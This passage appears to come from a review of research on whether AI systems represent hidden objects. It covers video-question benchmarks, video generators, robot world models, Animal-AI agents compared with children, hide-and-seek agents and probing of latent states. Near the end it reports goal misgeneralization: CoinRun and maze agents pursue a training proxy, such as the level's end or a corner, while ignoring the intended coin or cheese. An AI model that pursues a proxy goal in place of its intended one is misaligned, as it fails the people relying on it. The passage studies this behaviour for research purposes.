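In 2019, the best baseline on descriptive questions was a network called MAC, which answered 86 per cent of them correctly. It answered only 25 per cent of the counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Another network, TVQA+, answered 49 per cent of the predictive questions and 4 per cent of the counterfactual ones correctly.

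Newer systems do much better, but their accuracy still differs between predictive and counterfactual questions. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 of the videos. Counterfactual questions have up to four options and predictive ones only two, and an answer counts as correct only if every option is judged correctly. To make the question types comparable, the table gives accuracy on single options, where guessing scores about 50 per cent for every type.

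| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 91% | 77% |
| Chain-of-Frames | 77% | 88% | 71% |
| PhysMind | 87% | 82% | 88% |

PhysMind answers a counterfactual question much as in the example above, by deleting an object from its reconstruction and running the scene again. It got 71 per cent of whole questions right, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.5. Its results on prediction are weaker, perhaps because it runs a scene for only 20 per cent longer than the video unless a question calls for more. For a five-second video, that is one extra second, and the event in question may happen later.

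PhysMind, like ADEPT, has objects and physics built in by its designers. Its success suggests that representing separate, lasting objects helps a system answer questions about causes, but not that a system will learn to represent them. An agent trained without language can't answer CLEVRER's questions, so it would have to show what it has learned about causes through its actions, as in the Animal-AI tasks where an agent must act to produce an effect.

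### When the model has to draw the future

Video generators produce the future as a video that researchers can compare with the real one, so they need no yes-or-no readout. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several generators the start of a video and measured how well the objects in the continuation overlapped with those in the true continuation. The score is the area the two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. A square object that is half its own width too far to the left scores one third, and one that is a full width out of place scores zero, the same as if it had vanished.

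Five of the simulated scenarios concern object permanence. Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 scored 0.74 when an object moved behind a row of thin columns, but 0.10 when it passed behind a single wall and had to reappear on the other side. The score does not distinguish an object that never came back from one that came back too late, so the 0.10 may not reflect a failure of object permanence. Cosmos 2.5 also placed objects badly in the three scenarios about falling and bouncing, which were not designed to hide objects. It averaged about 0.22 on those, compared with 0.38 on the five about permanence.

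WorldBench's measurements of gravity support the same conclusion. In real footage of falling objects, the researchers measured an acceleration of 9.78 metres per second squared, close to the true value of 9.81. When models continued the footage, objects accelerated at 8.9 on average in one version of Cosmos 2 and at 4.8 in Cosmos 2.5, with large differences between videos. The paths usually looked realistic. An object that falls at half the proper rate still persists, so this kind of error is evidence of bad physics rather than of a missing object.

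Other errors do involve missing objects. In *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), 90 people with science or engineering degrees marked physical errors in videos from five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Each generator had started from a caption and the first frame of a real video. Despite its name, the study does not use Physion's question about contact. The annotators found at least one error in 83.3 per cent of the third-person videos and 93.5 per cent of the first-person ones, which were based on footage of people working in kitchens. Violations of object permanence were among the two most common kinds of error in the first-person videos.

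Those percentages would probably be lower for ordinary videos, because the researchers chose scenes with clear physical interactions and counted a video as faulty if it contained even one error. But the first-person result matters more for agents, because their cameras also move and objects repeatedly go out of sight.

### Robot models that track the arm and lose the object

Some world models take a robot's actions as input, so a robot could use them to plan. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models predict the results of those actions. The researchers recorded the commands sent to a real robot's arms as it picked up fruit, hung towels, poured water and pulled drawers. Each model then received the first image of an attempt and the same commands, and generated a video of what would follow. About 40 per cent of the real attempts in the main test had failed,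 so a model could not do well by always showing success.

One measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, compares where things are in the generated and real videos. Over the first 30 seconds, a model called IRASim scored 78.8 for the robot's arm but 29.1 for the object it was handling. Cosmos 3, a newer member of the Cosmos family, scored 89.4 and 45.4. Every model in the study scored higher for the arm than for the object. In one example, the real gripper closed without grasping the fruit, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting it.

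The commands largely determine where the arm goes, so a model can draw the arm correctly without predicting the effects of any contact. The object moves only if the gripper catches it, and the model has to predict whether that happens. But the arm is also large and rigid, while some of the objects are small or soft, so the gap does not measure physical understanding alone. A single mistake can also count many times, because once a model has wrongly shown a fruit in the gripper, the fruit will be in the wrong place for as long as the arm carries it.

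Duan and colleagues also scored the outcome of each attempt separately from the motion. In one drawer-pulling video, the motion scored 80.8, but the outcome scored zero because the model's video ended with the drawer open when it was really closed. In a towel-hanging video, the outcome scored 100 because the model correctly showed the gripper holding the towel, but the motion scored 9.7 because the arm and towel had followed the wrong path. A robot that planned with a model that made the first kind of error could count a failed task as finished.

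Errors also build up over time. Cosmos 3's combined score fell from 54 over the first 30 seconds to 27 over whole episodes of about two minutes. The score of GE-Sim 2.0, the best model on this robot, fell from 74 to 63. GE-Sim 2.0 receives the arm's planned position as a map aligned with the image. This may explain its lead, but its training and memory also differ from those of the other models.

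### Following one ball and not another

A low score on any of these tests is weak evidence that a system does not represent objects. PhysMind has a separate track for every object, yet it got 40 per cent of the Physion++ videos wrong. Human adults also represent lasting objects, yet for about a tenth of Physion's clips, no more than a third of participants gave the right answer. Many of those clips showed something so close to falling that a tiny difference decided the outcome.

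A high score is better evidence if the answer depends on which object is which. Suppose a video shows two grey balls that look identical, but a collision reveals that one is much heavier. Both roll behind a screen, and when they come out, one is heading for a domino. Whether the domino falls depends on whether this is the heavy ball. Neither appearance nor a general rule about grey balls can settle that, so the system has to use speed and direction to match each ball that emerges with one that went in. CLEVRER excludes such cases because no two objects in a video may share the same shape, material and colour.

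As in Animal-AI, a control version without the screen would help explain a failure. A system that failed both versions might be tracking the balls well but be unable to predict whether a heavy ball knocks over a domino.

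## Searching for hidden things in a simulated arena: the Animal-AI tests

An agent in the Animal-AI arena earns its reward only by reaching a ball, whereas a video model can predict where a ball will emerge from behind a screen without having to fetch it. The Animal-AI tests are therefore more like Piaget's searches for a covered toy than like looking-time experiments. They also share a weakness with Piaget's searches, because an agent can fail to find a hidden ball for reasons unrelated to object permanence.

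### The arena and its ten levels

The arena is a fenced square 40 times as wide as the agent. Experimenters can place walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers and blocks that the agent can push in it. Green and yellow spheres both give rewards, but only a green one ends the episode, so the best score may require leaving the green sphere until last. Touching a red zone subtracts one point and ends the episode. Experimenters can also switch off the lights, which sets every pixel of the camera image to zero.

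*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) presents 300 tasks for this arena, most of them adapted from animal experiments. Each task has three slightly different versions, making 900 in all, which later papers group into ten levels of 90.

| Level | What the agent faces |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Spheres in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | A choice between rewards that are all in view |
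| 3. Static obstacles | Rewards partly or wholly behind walls, ramps or tunnels |
| 4. Avoidance | Rewards close to danger zones |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Rewards out of sight, or resting on something out of reach |
| 6. Generalisation | Earlier tasks with changed colours and shapes |
| 7. Internal modelling | Earlier tasks in which the lights go off at intervals |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Rewards that move out of sight behind other objects |
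| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choices between different numbers of rewards, some of them hidden |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Rewards that the agent can reach only by moving other objects |

In one lights-out task, the agent first sees a green sphere in the middle of a red zone. The lights go off, and in the dark the sphere rolls out of the zone and behind a wall on the left. When the lights come back on, the agent sees an empty red zone. An agent that heads for where it last saw the sphere will enter the red zone and fail. An agent that represents the sphere as still existing can infer that it has gone behind something, but an agent that habitually looks behind walls would also find the sphere.

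Another task is based on the trap tube, an apparatus that researchers have used with great apes. The agent can move a green sphere only by pushing one of two blocks. Pushing the right block knocks the sphere into a red zone, where the agent cannot collect it, so the agent must push the left one. It has to predict the result of each push beforehand because it cannot undo a mistake. However, an agent that chose a block at random would succeed half the time, and one that always pushed the left block would pass this version every time.

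Animal researchers check for such habits by making the trap harmless, for example by moving it to the top of the tube, and then seeing whether the subject still avoids it. This check can mislead, though. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) point out in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* that human adults sometimes keep avoiding a harmless trap even though they know that objects don't fall upwards.

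### Sixty teams and a hidden test

The tasks were secret when Crosby and colleagues first used them, in a 2019 competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They could build any training arenas from the same set of objects, but they received only limited information about the tests. When they submitted an agent, they learned only how many tests it had passed. This made it hard to succeed by training on the test tasks.

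Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr, which was trained with PPO and had a memory that carried information between steps. He designed its training arenas by hand, watched how it behaved, and changed the arenas or the reward to correct what it did badly. For example, he gave it a small reward for vertical movement so that it would seek out ramps.

The table shows some of the results. The averages include only entries that passed more tests overall than a simple hand-coded agent, which steers towards the colours of rewards and away from those of dangers.

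| Kind of task | Best entry | Average | Hand-coded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Y-shaped mazes | 88.4% | 76.3% | 72.5% |
| Lights going off | 57.8% | 40.5% | 28.9% |
| Support and gravity | 44.4% | 30.6% | 40.7% |
| Detours around barriers | 31.1% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Object permanence | 25.6% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool use | 9.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The low scores on object permanence are hard to interpret given the scores on detours. An agent that cannot get around a barrier to reach a sphere in plain view will not reach one that has rolled behind a wall, whether or not it represents the hidden sphere as still existing.

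On the tasks testing support and gravity, the average entry did worse than the hand-coded agent. Crosby and colleagues found that many entries ignored food in the top half of the camera image, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. These agents could collect a green sphere from the floor, but they were pursuing something closer to "green in the lower half of the image" than a sphere that could be anywhere.

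### Children in the same arena

For the 2022 comparison, Voudouris and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game. Children aged six to ten played it at home with the arrow keys. After excluding any child or agent that did badly on the easiest level, the researchers compared 52 children with 30 agents from the competition. The children had twice as long as the agents for each task because they react more slowly.

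On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. A randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child on the object permanence level only about 5 per cent of the time. The gap was slightly larger on static obstacles (3 per cent), so the agents' difficulty was not specific to objects that disappear.

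In the 2022 comparison, Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, both drove into a transparent wall and kept pushing towards the reward behind it. In a task where a sphere dropped into a hole, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of searching, possibly because it was rewarded for vertical movement. It reached a sphere inside a Y-shaped fence, but failed when the experimenters swapped the positions of the agent and the sphere.

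The two agents outscored the average child on some lights-out tasks. Voudouris and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents received their own velocity as numbers at every step, while the children had to read it from a display under time pressure. An agent already moving towards a sphere could use these numbers to stay on course in the dark without a lasting internal picture of the arena.

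The children's failures suggest that a low score on these tests may not mean a missing concept. On average, the children did badly at using a hook-shaped block to get a sphere out of a red zone, though human infants can solve a similar problem with real objects at around 42 weeks. The children certainly had the necessary concepts, but the virtual hook was too large to see all at once and the game had no action for pulling. Their scores also depended partly on experience with video games and did not rise reliably with age.

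### The same algorithm in first place and sixty-first

In the paper that describes the current version of the arena, Voudouris and colleagues trained standard versions of PPO and Dreamer-v3 on the testbed. Both agents started with one version of each task in level 1. The researchers added another level every two million steps, then trained the agents for five million more steps on all ten levels, for a total of 25 million. They tested the agents on all 900 tasks, a third of which the agents had practised.

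Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition, a hand-coded agent 27th, an agent that acts at random 60th, and PPO 61st. Dreamer-v3 did better than chance on four levels, but not on the object permanence level.

Trrrrr and ironbar, which took first and second place, also used PPO, in customised versions. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million, each in training arenas built by its designer. Neither had practised the test tasks or had a world model like Dreamer-v3's. The choice of algorithm therefore explains little of the difference between first place and 61st. The customisation and the training arenas mattered much more, so it is risky to conclude from one poor result that a kind of agent cannot learn something.

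However, longer training did not reliably help with hidden objects. In the 2022 comparison, ironbar scored higher than about a quarter of the children on the object permanence level. Trrrrr, which had trained for more than three times as long, scored at the bottom of the children's range.

### Cups, holes and rolling spheres

The testbed has only 90 tasks on object permanence, and a low score on them could have many causes. Voudouris and other researchers therefore built O-PIAAGETS, a collection of more than 12,000 object permanence tasks with matching controls. The 2024 study by Voudouris and colleagues used three groups of these tasks, adapted from tests of primates and chicks.

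- **Cups:** the sphere drops into one of three walled enclosures. Agents attempted 1,512 hidden tasks and 432 visible ones.
- **Grid:** the agent stands on a large ramp and watches the sphere fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. Deep holes hide the sphere, while shallow ones leave it in view. There were 192 hidden tasks and 240 visible ones.
- **Chick:** the sphere rolls to one side of the arena, sometimes in the dark. There were 126 hidden tasks and 1,454 visible ones.

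With a set of basic tasks, such as climbing a ramp or going round a wall, this made 4,202 tasks. The researchers trained five agents with Dreamer-v3 and five with PPO, giving each a different curriculum:

1. the basic tasks only, for 2 million steps
2. the basic tasks and 300 visible tasks, for 4 million steps
3. the basic tasks and all the visible tasks, for 8 million steps
4. the basic tasks, 300 visible tasks and 300 hidden tasks, for 6 million steps
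5. the basic tasks, all the visible tasks and 300 hidden tasks, for 10 million steps

Thirty children aged four to seven also took part, using a small controller to help "Farmer John" find apples and avoid lava. They practised on basic and visible tasks as often as they liked, then played 38 hidden ones. Overall, the four-year-olds passed 68 per cent of the tasks they played and the seven-year-olds 86 per cent, although there were only three seven-year-olds.

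The table shows the percentage of tasks passed. "Dreamer 3" is the Dreamer-v3 agent that followed the third curriculum, and so on.

| | Basic | Cups, visible | Cups, hidden | Grid, visible | Grid, hidden | Chick, visible | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Hand-coded agent | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
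| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer 2 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Dreamer 5 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random agents | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

The PPO agents did worse, and none passed more than 5 per cent of any group of hidden tasks. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence.

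The cup task provides almost no evidence about how the learning agents handle hidden objects, because they failed it even when the sphere stayed in view. The children scored lower on visible cups than on hidden cups, but this needs no special explanation, since the visible-cup score comes from a single practice task and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Dreamer 3 and the holes in the floor

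The grid task is more informative. Dreamer 3 passed 169 of the 240 visible tasks, or 70.42 per cent, almost the same as the children's 70.83 per cent. It could therefore see the sphere, get down the ramp and drop into the right hole. When deep holes hid the sphere, it passed 11 of 192 tasks, or 5.73 per cent, while the children still passed 69.18 per cent. Dreamer 3 did hardly better on these hidden tasks than the hand-coded agent, which has no memory and passed 3.85 per cent.

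Control tasks are meant to reveal this pattern. But the two versions also differed in how familiar they were to Dreamer 3, which had practised every visible grid task and no hidden ones. The children had also practised only visible tasks, but they had years of experience with real things that go out of sight.

Dreamer 4 had trained on some hidden tasks, but it too passed only 5.73 per cent of the hidden grid tasks, so a little practice did not solve the problem. This evidence is limited because Dreamer 4 passed only 20.83 per cent of the visible grid tasks, so its training seems to have gone badly in general.

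An agent that always dropped into a hole at random would pass a quarter of the tasks with four holes, an eighth of those with eight and a twelfth (8.3 per cent) of those with twelve. Dreamer 3 scored below 8.3 per cent, which suggests that forgetting which hole the sphere had fallen into was not its only problem. It probably often failed to enter any hole in time, or kept favouring wrong ones. Its training had never rewarded it for going to a hole with no green in view, so it may have had no habit of searching.

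The researchers recorded the agents' paths but reported no analysis of them. If Dreamer 3 moved towards the hole the sphere had fallen into and stopped at the edge, that would suggest it remembered the location but had not learned to drop into an apparently empty hole. If its path did not depend on where the sphere had fallen, it would be more likely that its latent state did not include the location, or at least that its policy did not use it.

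### How an agent with no memory finds the sphere

The hand-coded agent passed 48.57 per cent of the hidden chick tasks, more than twice as many as Dreamer 3. Its fixed rules take it round any wall in its way, and it also starts moving round things if it is standing still.

The agent can find a hidden object without ever representing it. Suppose a sphere rolls behind a wall while the agent is frozen. When the agent can move, it has no record of the sphere and sees no reward to approach, but its rules still take it around a wall. If the sphere is on the other side, it comes into view and the agent goes straight to it.

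The same rules work badly in the other two groups, probably because moving around doesn't bring the sphere into view. A deep hole hides the sphere until the agent is almost on top of it, and an agent that climbs into the wrong cup cannot get out. That makes the grid task a better test of object permanence. Children beat the memoryless agent by 65 percentage points on hidden grid tasks, but by only about 20 on hidden chick tasks.

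Dreamer 4 passed 26.6 per cent of the visible chick tasks and 25.4 per cent of the hidden ones. It did far better than the random agents, and hiding the sphere seemed to make no difference. These results are less impressive because an agent can do almost twice as well without representing anything out of sight.

### A missing concept or weak training?

Psychologists have both overestimated and underestimated animals' abilities. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe early studies in which researchers concluded that dogs lack object permanence. An experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container to a new place out of the dog's view, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later research showed that the container had distracted them and they had followed it instead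 of searching for the reward. Dogs did better on other tests, which suggests that they do have object permanence.

The opposite mistake is to credit a subject with an ability it lacks. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof, but was responding to cues his owner gave without realising it. Voudouris and colleagues could have made a similar mistake about Dreamer 4, on a smaller scale, if they had compared it only with random agents in the 2024 study.

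The 2024 study may well underestimate what such agents can learn. Dreamer 5 trained for longest and on the widest range of tasks, yet it passed under 2 per cent of all tasks, compared with 9 per cent for the random agents. It passed fewer than a tenth of the basic tasks, although it had trained on them, while Dreamer 1 passed 80 per cent of them with a fifth of the training. Adding tasks seems to have disrupted what the agents had learned earlier, and testing an agent in that state cannot show whether it has object permanence. The study also trained only one agent per algorithm on each curriculum, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

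Dreamer 3's results on the grid are harder to dismiss, because its training clearly worked for the visible version. They are good evidence that learning to fetch visible spheres for 8 million steps did not teach this agent to search for hidden ones, but much weaker evidence about the effects of longer training or of training that made hidden objects matter more often. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and curricula they used. Their paper on the arena leaves open whether a curriculum that adapts to the agent would work better, and cites DeepMind's work with XLand, a three-dimensional world built on the same game engine. DeepMind had not released XLand by January 2025, so outside researchers could not readily repeat the arena's tests there.

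### Counting boxes after hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had far more training. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. Seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

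The agents earned no reward for using objects, but competition made objects useful. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. Later, the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelter, until the hiders learned to lock every box first. The agents took 31.7 billion steps to reach the stage at which hiders locked the ramps, about 3,000 times as many as in the longest curriculum in the 2024 study.

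These agents received the position and velocity of each object and player instead of a camera image, and the simulator left out any that were behind something or outside a 135-degree field of view. The agents therefore only had to learn to keep track of whatever was left out, not to discover objects for themselves.

To test this, Baker and colleagues fixed an agent in place while six boxes moved at random to the left or right and disappeared behind walls. They then froze the agent's parameters and trained a probe to read from its memory how many boxes had gone left. Always answering "three" would be right 31 per cent of the time. Even an untrained network can retain some trace of what it receives, so they trained the probe on a network with random parameters as well. They also compared the agent with others that had trained by exploring, with a reward for reaching rarely visited states.

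Fully trained hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse at counting than the exploring agents. Agents from the earliest stage of the game, when they could only run and chase, did extremely well, better than agents from every later stage and all the comparison agents. The ability disappeared as the agents became more skilled with boxes and ramps. Exploring agents that had learned to move boxes most also did worse at counting. Baker and colleagues suggest that counting may depend on something not closely related to skill with objects.

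Skilled use of objects does not guarantee a good memory for hidden ones, and longer training can weaken that memory. This fits the idea that an agent keeps only what helps it earn reward, but the experiment did not test why the ability was lost. A high score also does not prove object permanence. An agent could score well by adding one to a tally whenever a box disappeared on the left, and the tally would stay the same even if the boxes then ceased to exist. A better test would let the agent see one box being removed from behind a wall, then check whether it knew how many were left.

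During training, a separate network estimated how well each agent was likely to do, using the complete state of the game, including everything hidden from the agent. When this network received only the agents' own observations, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got past the ramp-climbing stage. The finished agents acted only on their own observations and memory. Information about hidden objects can therefore help train an agent that never receives it directly.

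### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave language models control of the Animal-AI agent. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 40 tasks that the children aged six to ten had played, three times each. The model received a camera image and replied with short commands, such as turning 90 degrees or moving ten units forward. It could also write out its reasoning. The program carried out the commands and sent back a new image.

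The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and a few on later ones, including the object permanence level. The ten best Olympics agents did at least as well as the models overall, and the children did clearly better than the models. On the object permanence level, the models and the Olympics agents had similar scores, but both scored too low for the test to reveal a difference.

The researchers added a worked example with pictures to the instructions for the first three levels only, and it made no consistent difference.

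As with the dogs, the procedure caused some of the failures. A model that turned the agent through 180 degrees saw only the final view and could miss a sphere halfway round. Models often lined the agent up almost correctly, went slightly past the sphere and had to turn back. To save money, the researchers also allowed at most 30 sets of commands per task. The models dated from mid-2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

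Even a perfect score by a language model would not show whether an agent can learn object permanence from experience in simulation. The models had instructions stating that green and yellow balls were rewards, red puddles were deadly, some walls were transparent and grey blocks could be pushed. They had also learned from an enormous amount of text by people who take object permanence for granted. A language model that sends the agent behind a wall to find a ball may be applying a concept it learned from that text. Dreamer 3 could learn that a sphere in a hole is still there only from images, rewards and the results of its own movements.

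## What internal activity holds about objects out of sight

The Dreamer-v3 agent that fetched spheres from shallow holes almost never fetched hidden ones from deep holes. Its behaviour alone does not show whether its latent state recorded where the sphere had fallen, but researchers can check by examining the latent state directly. So far they have done this more thoroughly for video models than for agents, and most of their work on agents concerns visible objects.

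### From reading a fact to showing its use

To test whether an agent's latent state records which side of the arena a sphere disappeared on, researchers could train a probe to predict the side from that state.

1. They freeze the agent, so that training the probe cannot change it.
2. They run the agent through thousands of episodes and record its latent state $h$ while a wall hides the sphere. The simulator supplies the right answer each time.
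3. They fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot h + b$ is positive when the sphere is on the left and negative when it is on the right.
4. They test the formula on new episodes.

If the probe does much better than chance, the fact is "decodable", meaning that the latent state differs consistently between the two cases. But the agent may have turned left to watch the sphere, and the probe may be detecting the turn. A large probe can also work out an answer from separate pieces of information that the agent never combines. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure with an untrained network, as in the hide-and-seek study, with the raw images, and with shuffled answers. If the probe fails, the latent state may still contain the fact in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

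A decodable fact may also have no effect on what the agent does. To find out, researchers have to change the latent state and watch what happens. Let $v$ be the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length one. The edit

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

removes whatever $h$ contains along that direction. If $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h\cdot v = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has nothing left along $v$. An agent that relied on this information should now search on the wrong side about as often as on the right one. A more telling edit inserts the corresponding component from an episode in which the sphere went the other way, after which the agent should search there.

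Any edit might disturb the agent, so researchers also need to know the effect of an unrelated edit of the same size. *Reading the Room* (2026) makes both kinds of edit in a small version of Dreamer-v3 and compares their effects with such a baseline. However, its subject is how often recent observations departed from the model's predictions, not objects.

### Questions for an agent that has no language

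Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, trained agents to explore an L-shaped room full of coloured objects such as chairs and teddy bears. An agent earned one point for each object it visited for the first time, and the points became available again once it had visited every object. It saw the room through a first-person camera and received no words.

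The probe was a separate network that started from the agent's latent state, received a question in English and gave a one-word answer. It learned from the correct answers, but the researchers blocked this training signal from reaching the agent. They scored the answers at the end of each 30-second episode, when the object the question was about might be out of view.

One agent learned only from reward. Two others also learned to predict what they would see several steps ahead, given their own actions. CPC|A learned to pick the true future view from a set of alternatives, and SimCore learned to generate the future image. For comparison, one probe received the questions but no information about the room, and another agent trained directly on the questions.

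| Question | Question alone | Reward only | CPC\|A | SimCore | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the green object? | 4% | 4% | 6% | 72% | 96% |
| What colour is the chair? | 10% | 10% | 8% | 81% | 81% |
| What colour is the chair near the table? | 9% | 9% | 10% | 59% | 72% |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24% | 38% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| All nine types | 29% | 31% | 32% | 60% | 63% |

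Deeper probes recovered more correct answers from SimCore, up to a point, but no probe recovered them from the agent that learned only from reward. SimCore's probe also did well above chance on combinations missing from its training. For example, it could answer "table" for a blue table after training only on tables of other colours and on other blue things. The agents ranked in the same order in a second simulated room.

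All these agents explored successfully, so earning the reward did not require storing the facts in a readable form. The CPC|A agent stored almost none of them yet explored about as well as SimCore's agent, so it is doubtful that SimCore's agent needed them to find its way. Das and colleagues did not test this by editing the latent state.

They conclude that the agent learns to maintain the identities and properties of objects. The evidence for properties is good, but these questions do not test permanence, because a record of what the agent had seen would be enough to answer them, as with the count of boxes in hide-and-seek.

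### A game of hiding things

Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, studied agents whose task depended more on hidden objects. In their game, Cache, an agent hides an object such as a tomato or a cup in a realistic simulated kitchen, and an opponent has to find it. The agent chooses a general location from a map, then a precise hiding place from a first-person view. In the kitchens used for training, it became better than people at hiding objects.

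The researchers distinguished two kinds of internal activity. A "static" representation depends only on the current image, so it cannot record an object that has just gone into a cupboard. A "dynamic" representation also depends on what the agent has seen and done before. Using tests loosely based on infant experiments, they found that the dynamic representations contained information about containment, occlusion and object permanence.

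This is some evidence that playing with objects can teach an agent to keep track of hidden ones. But the agents also trained on additional prediction tasks, so the game's reward may not fully explain the result. Weihs and colleagues set out to learn what the agents represent, not whether an agent uses its representation of a hidden cup to search for it.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

The clearest demonstration that an agent uses the information read from its internal activity comes from a study of a maze-solving network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right corner of the maze.

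About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. By inspecting these grids, the researchers found 11 channels whose activity was high where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a key junction in 40 per cent of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The network therefore used these channels mainly, but not exclusively, for the location of the cheese.

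Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the cheese was elsewhere, though this did not work for every location. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

The network can see the whole maze at once and has no memory, so the result is not evidence about hidden objects. It does show that finding an object in an agent's internal activity is not enough to establish the agent's goal. When the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse often ignored it and went to the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the junction, to predict which of the two the mouse would choose. Their predictions were 82 per cent accurate, while always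 predicting the cheese would have been 71 per cent accurate.

The network came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), which also describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left and earns ten points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

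The agent sometimes hit the coin by accident, which can make the failure look smaller than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 56 per cent. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

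Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent pursued colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. A green sign in the Animal-AI arena would similarly test whether an agent pursues green things or spheres.

The agent in the coin experiment did not pursue the coin, but its behavior does not show whether its internal activity represented the coin. The maze network, by contrast, already represented the cheese, and a small edit could redirect the mouse.

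### World models that act

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed the internal activity of Dreamer-v3 and two other systems on three simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. In most conditions, their probes' errors for position were 0 to 7 per cent of those of a probe trained on shuffled answers. The errors for velocity were 3 to 22 per cent, and were larger for agents that learned from images than for those given the true state.

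Each model also predicted its latent states many steps ahead. The score measured how closely these matched the states it later computed from real observations, with 100 per cent for a perfect match. On the cart task, Dreamer-v3 scored 95 per cent after ten steps when it received the true state and 64 per cent when it received images. TD-MPC2 scored only 30 per cent with images. Both agents could still earn high rewards when their predictions were inaccurate.

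Probes can miss errors in a world model's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true simulator as the world model and added noise to its predictions. The probes still recovered every state perfectly, but the reward fell. Similarly, a latent state might encode a ball's position correctly as it rolls behind a wall but place it wrongly a second later, especially if the encoded velocity was already inaccurate.

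In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a linear probe explained 85 per cent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position in IRIS and 81 per cent in DIAMOND. The same probe failed on raw pixels, so the models had put the ball's position into a form that a linear probe could read. The paddle's position could be decoded almost perfectly from the models, but also from the pixels.

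Zhang then pushed IRIS's internal activity along the probe's directions and found that stronger pushes changed its predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. This is weak evidence that the model uses those directions to represent the ball, because stronger pushes in almost any direction might have the same effect, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measurement also covers only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

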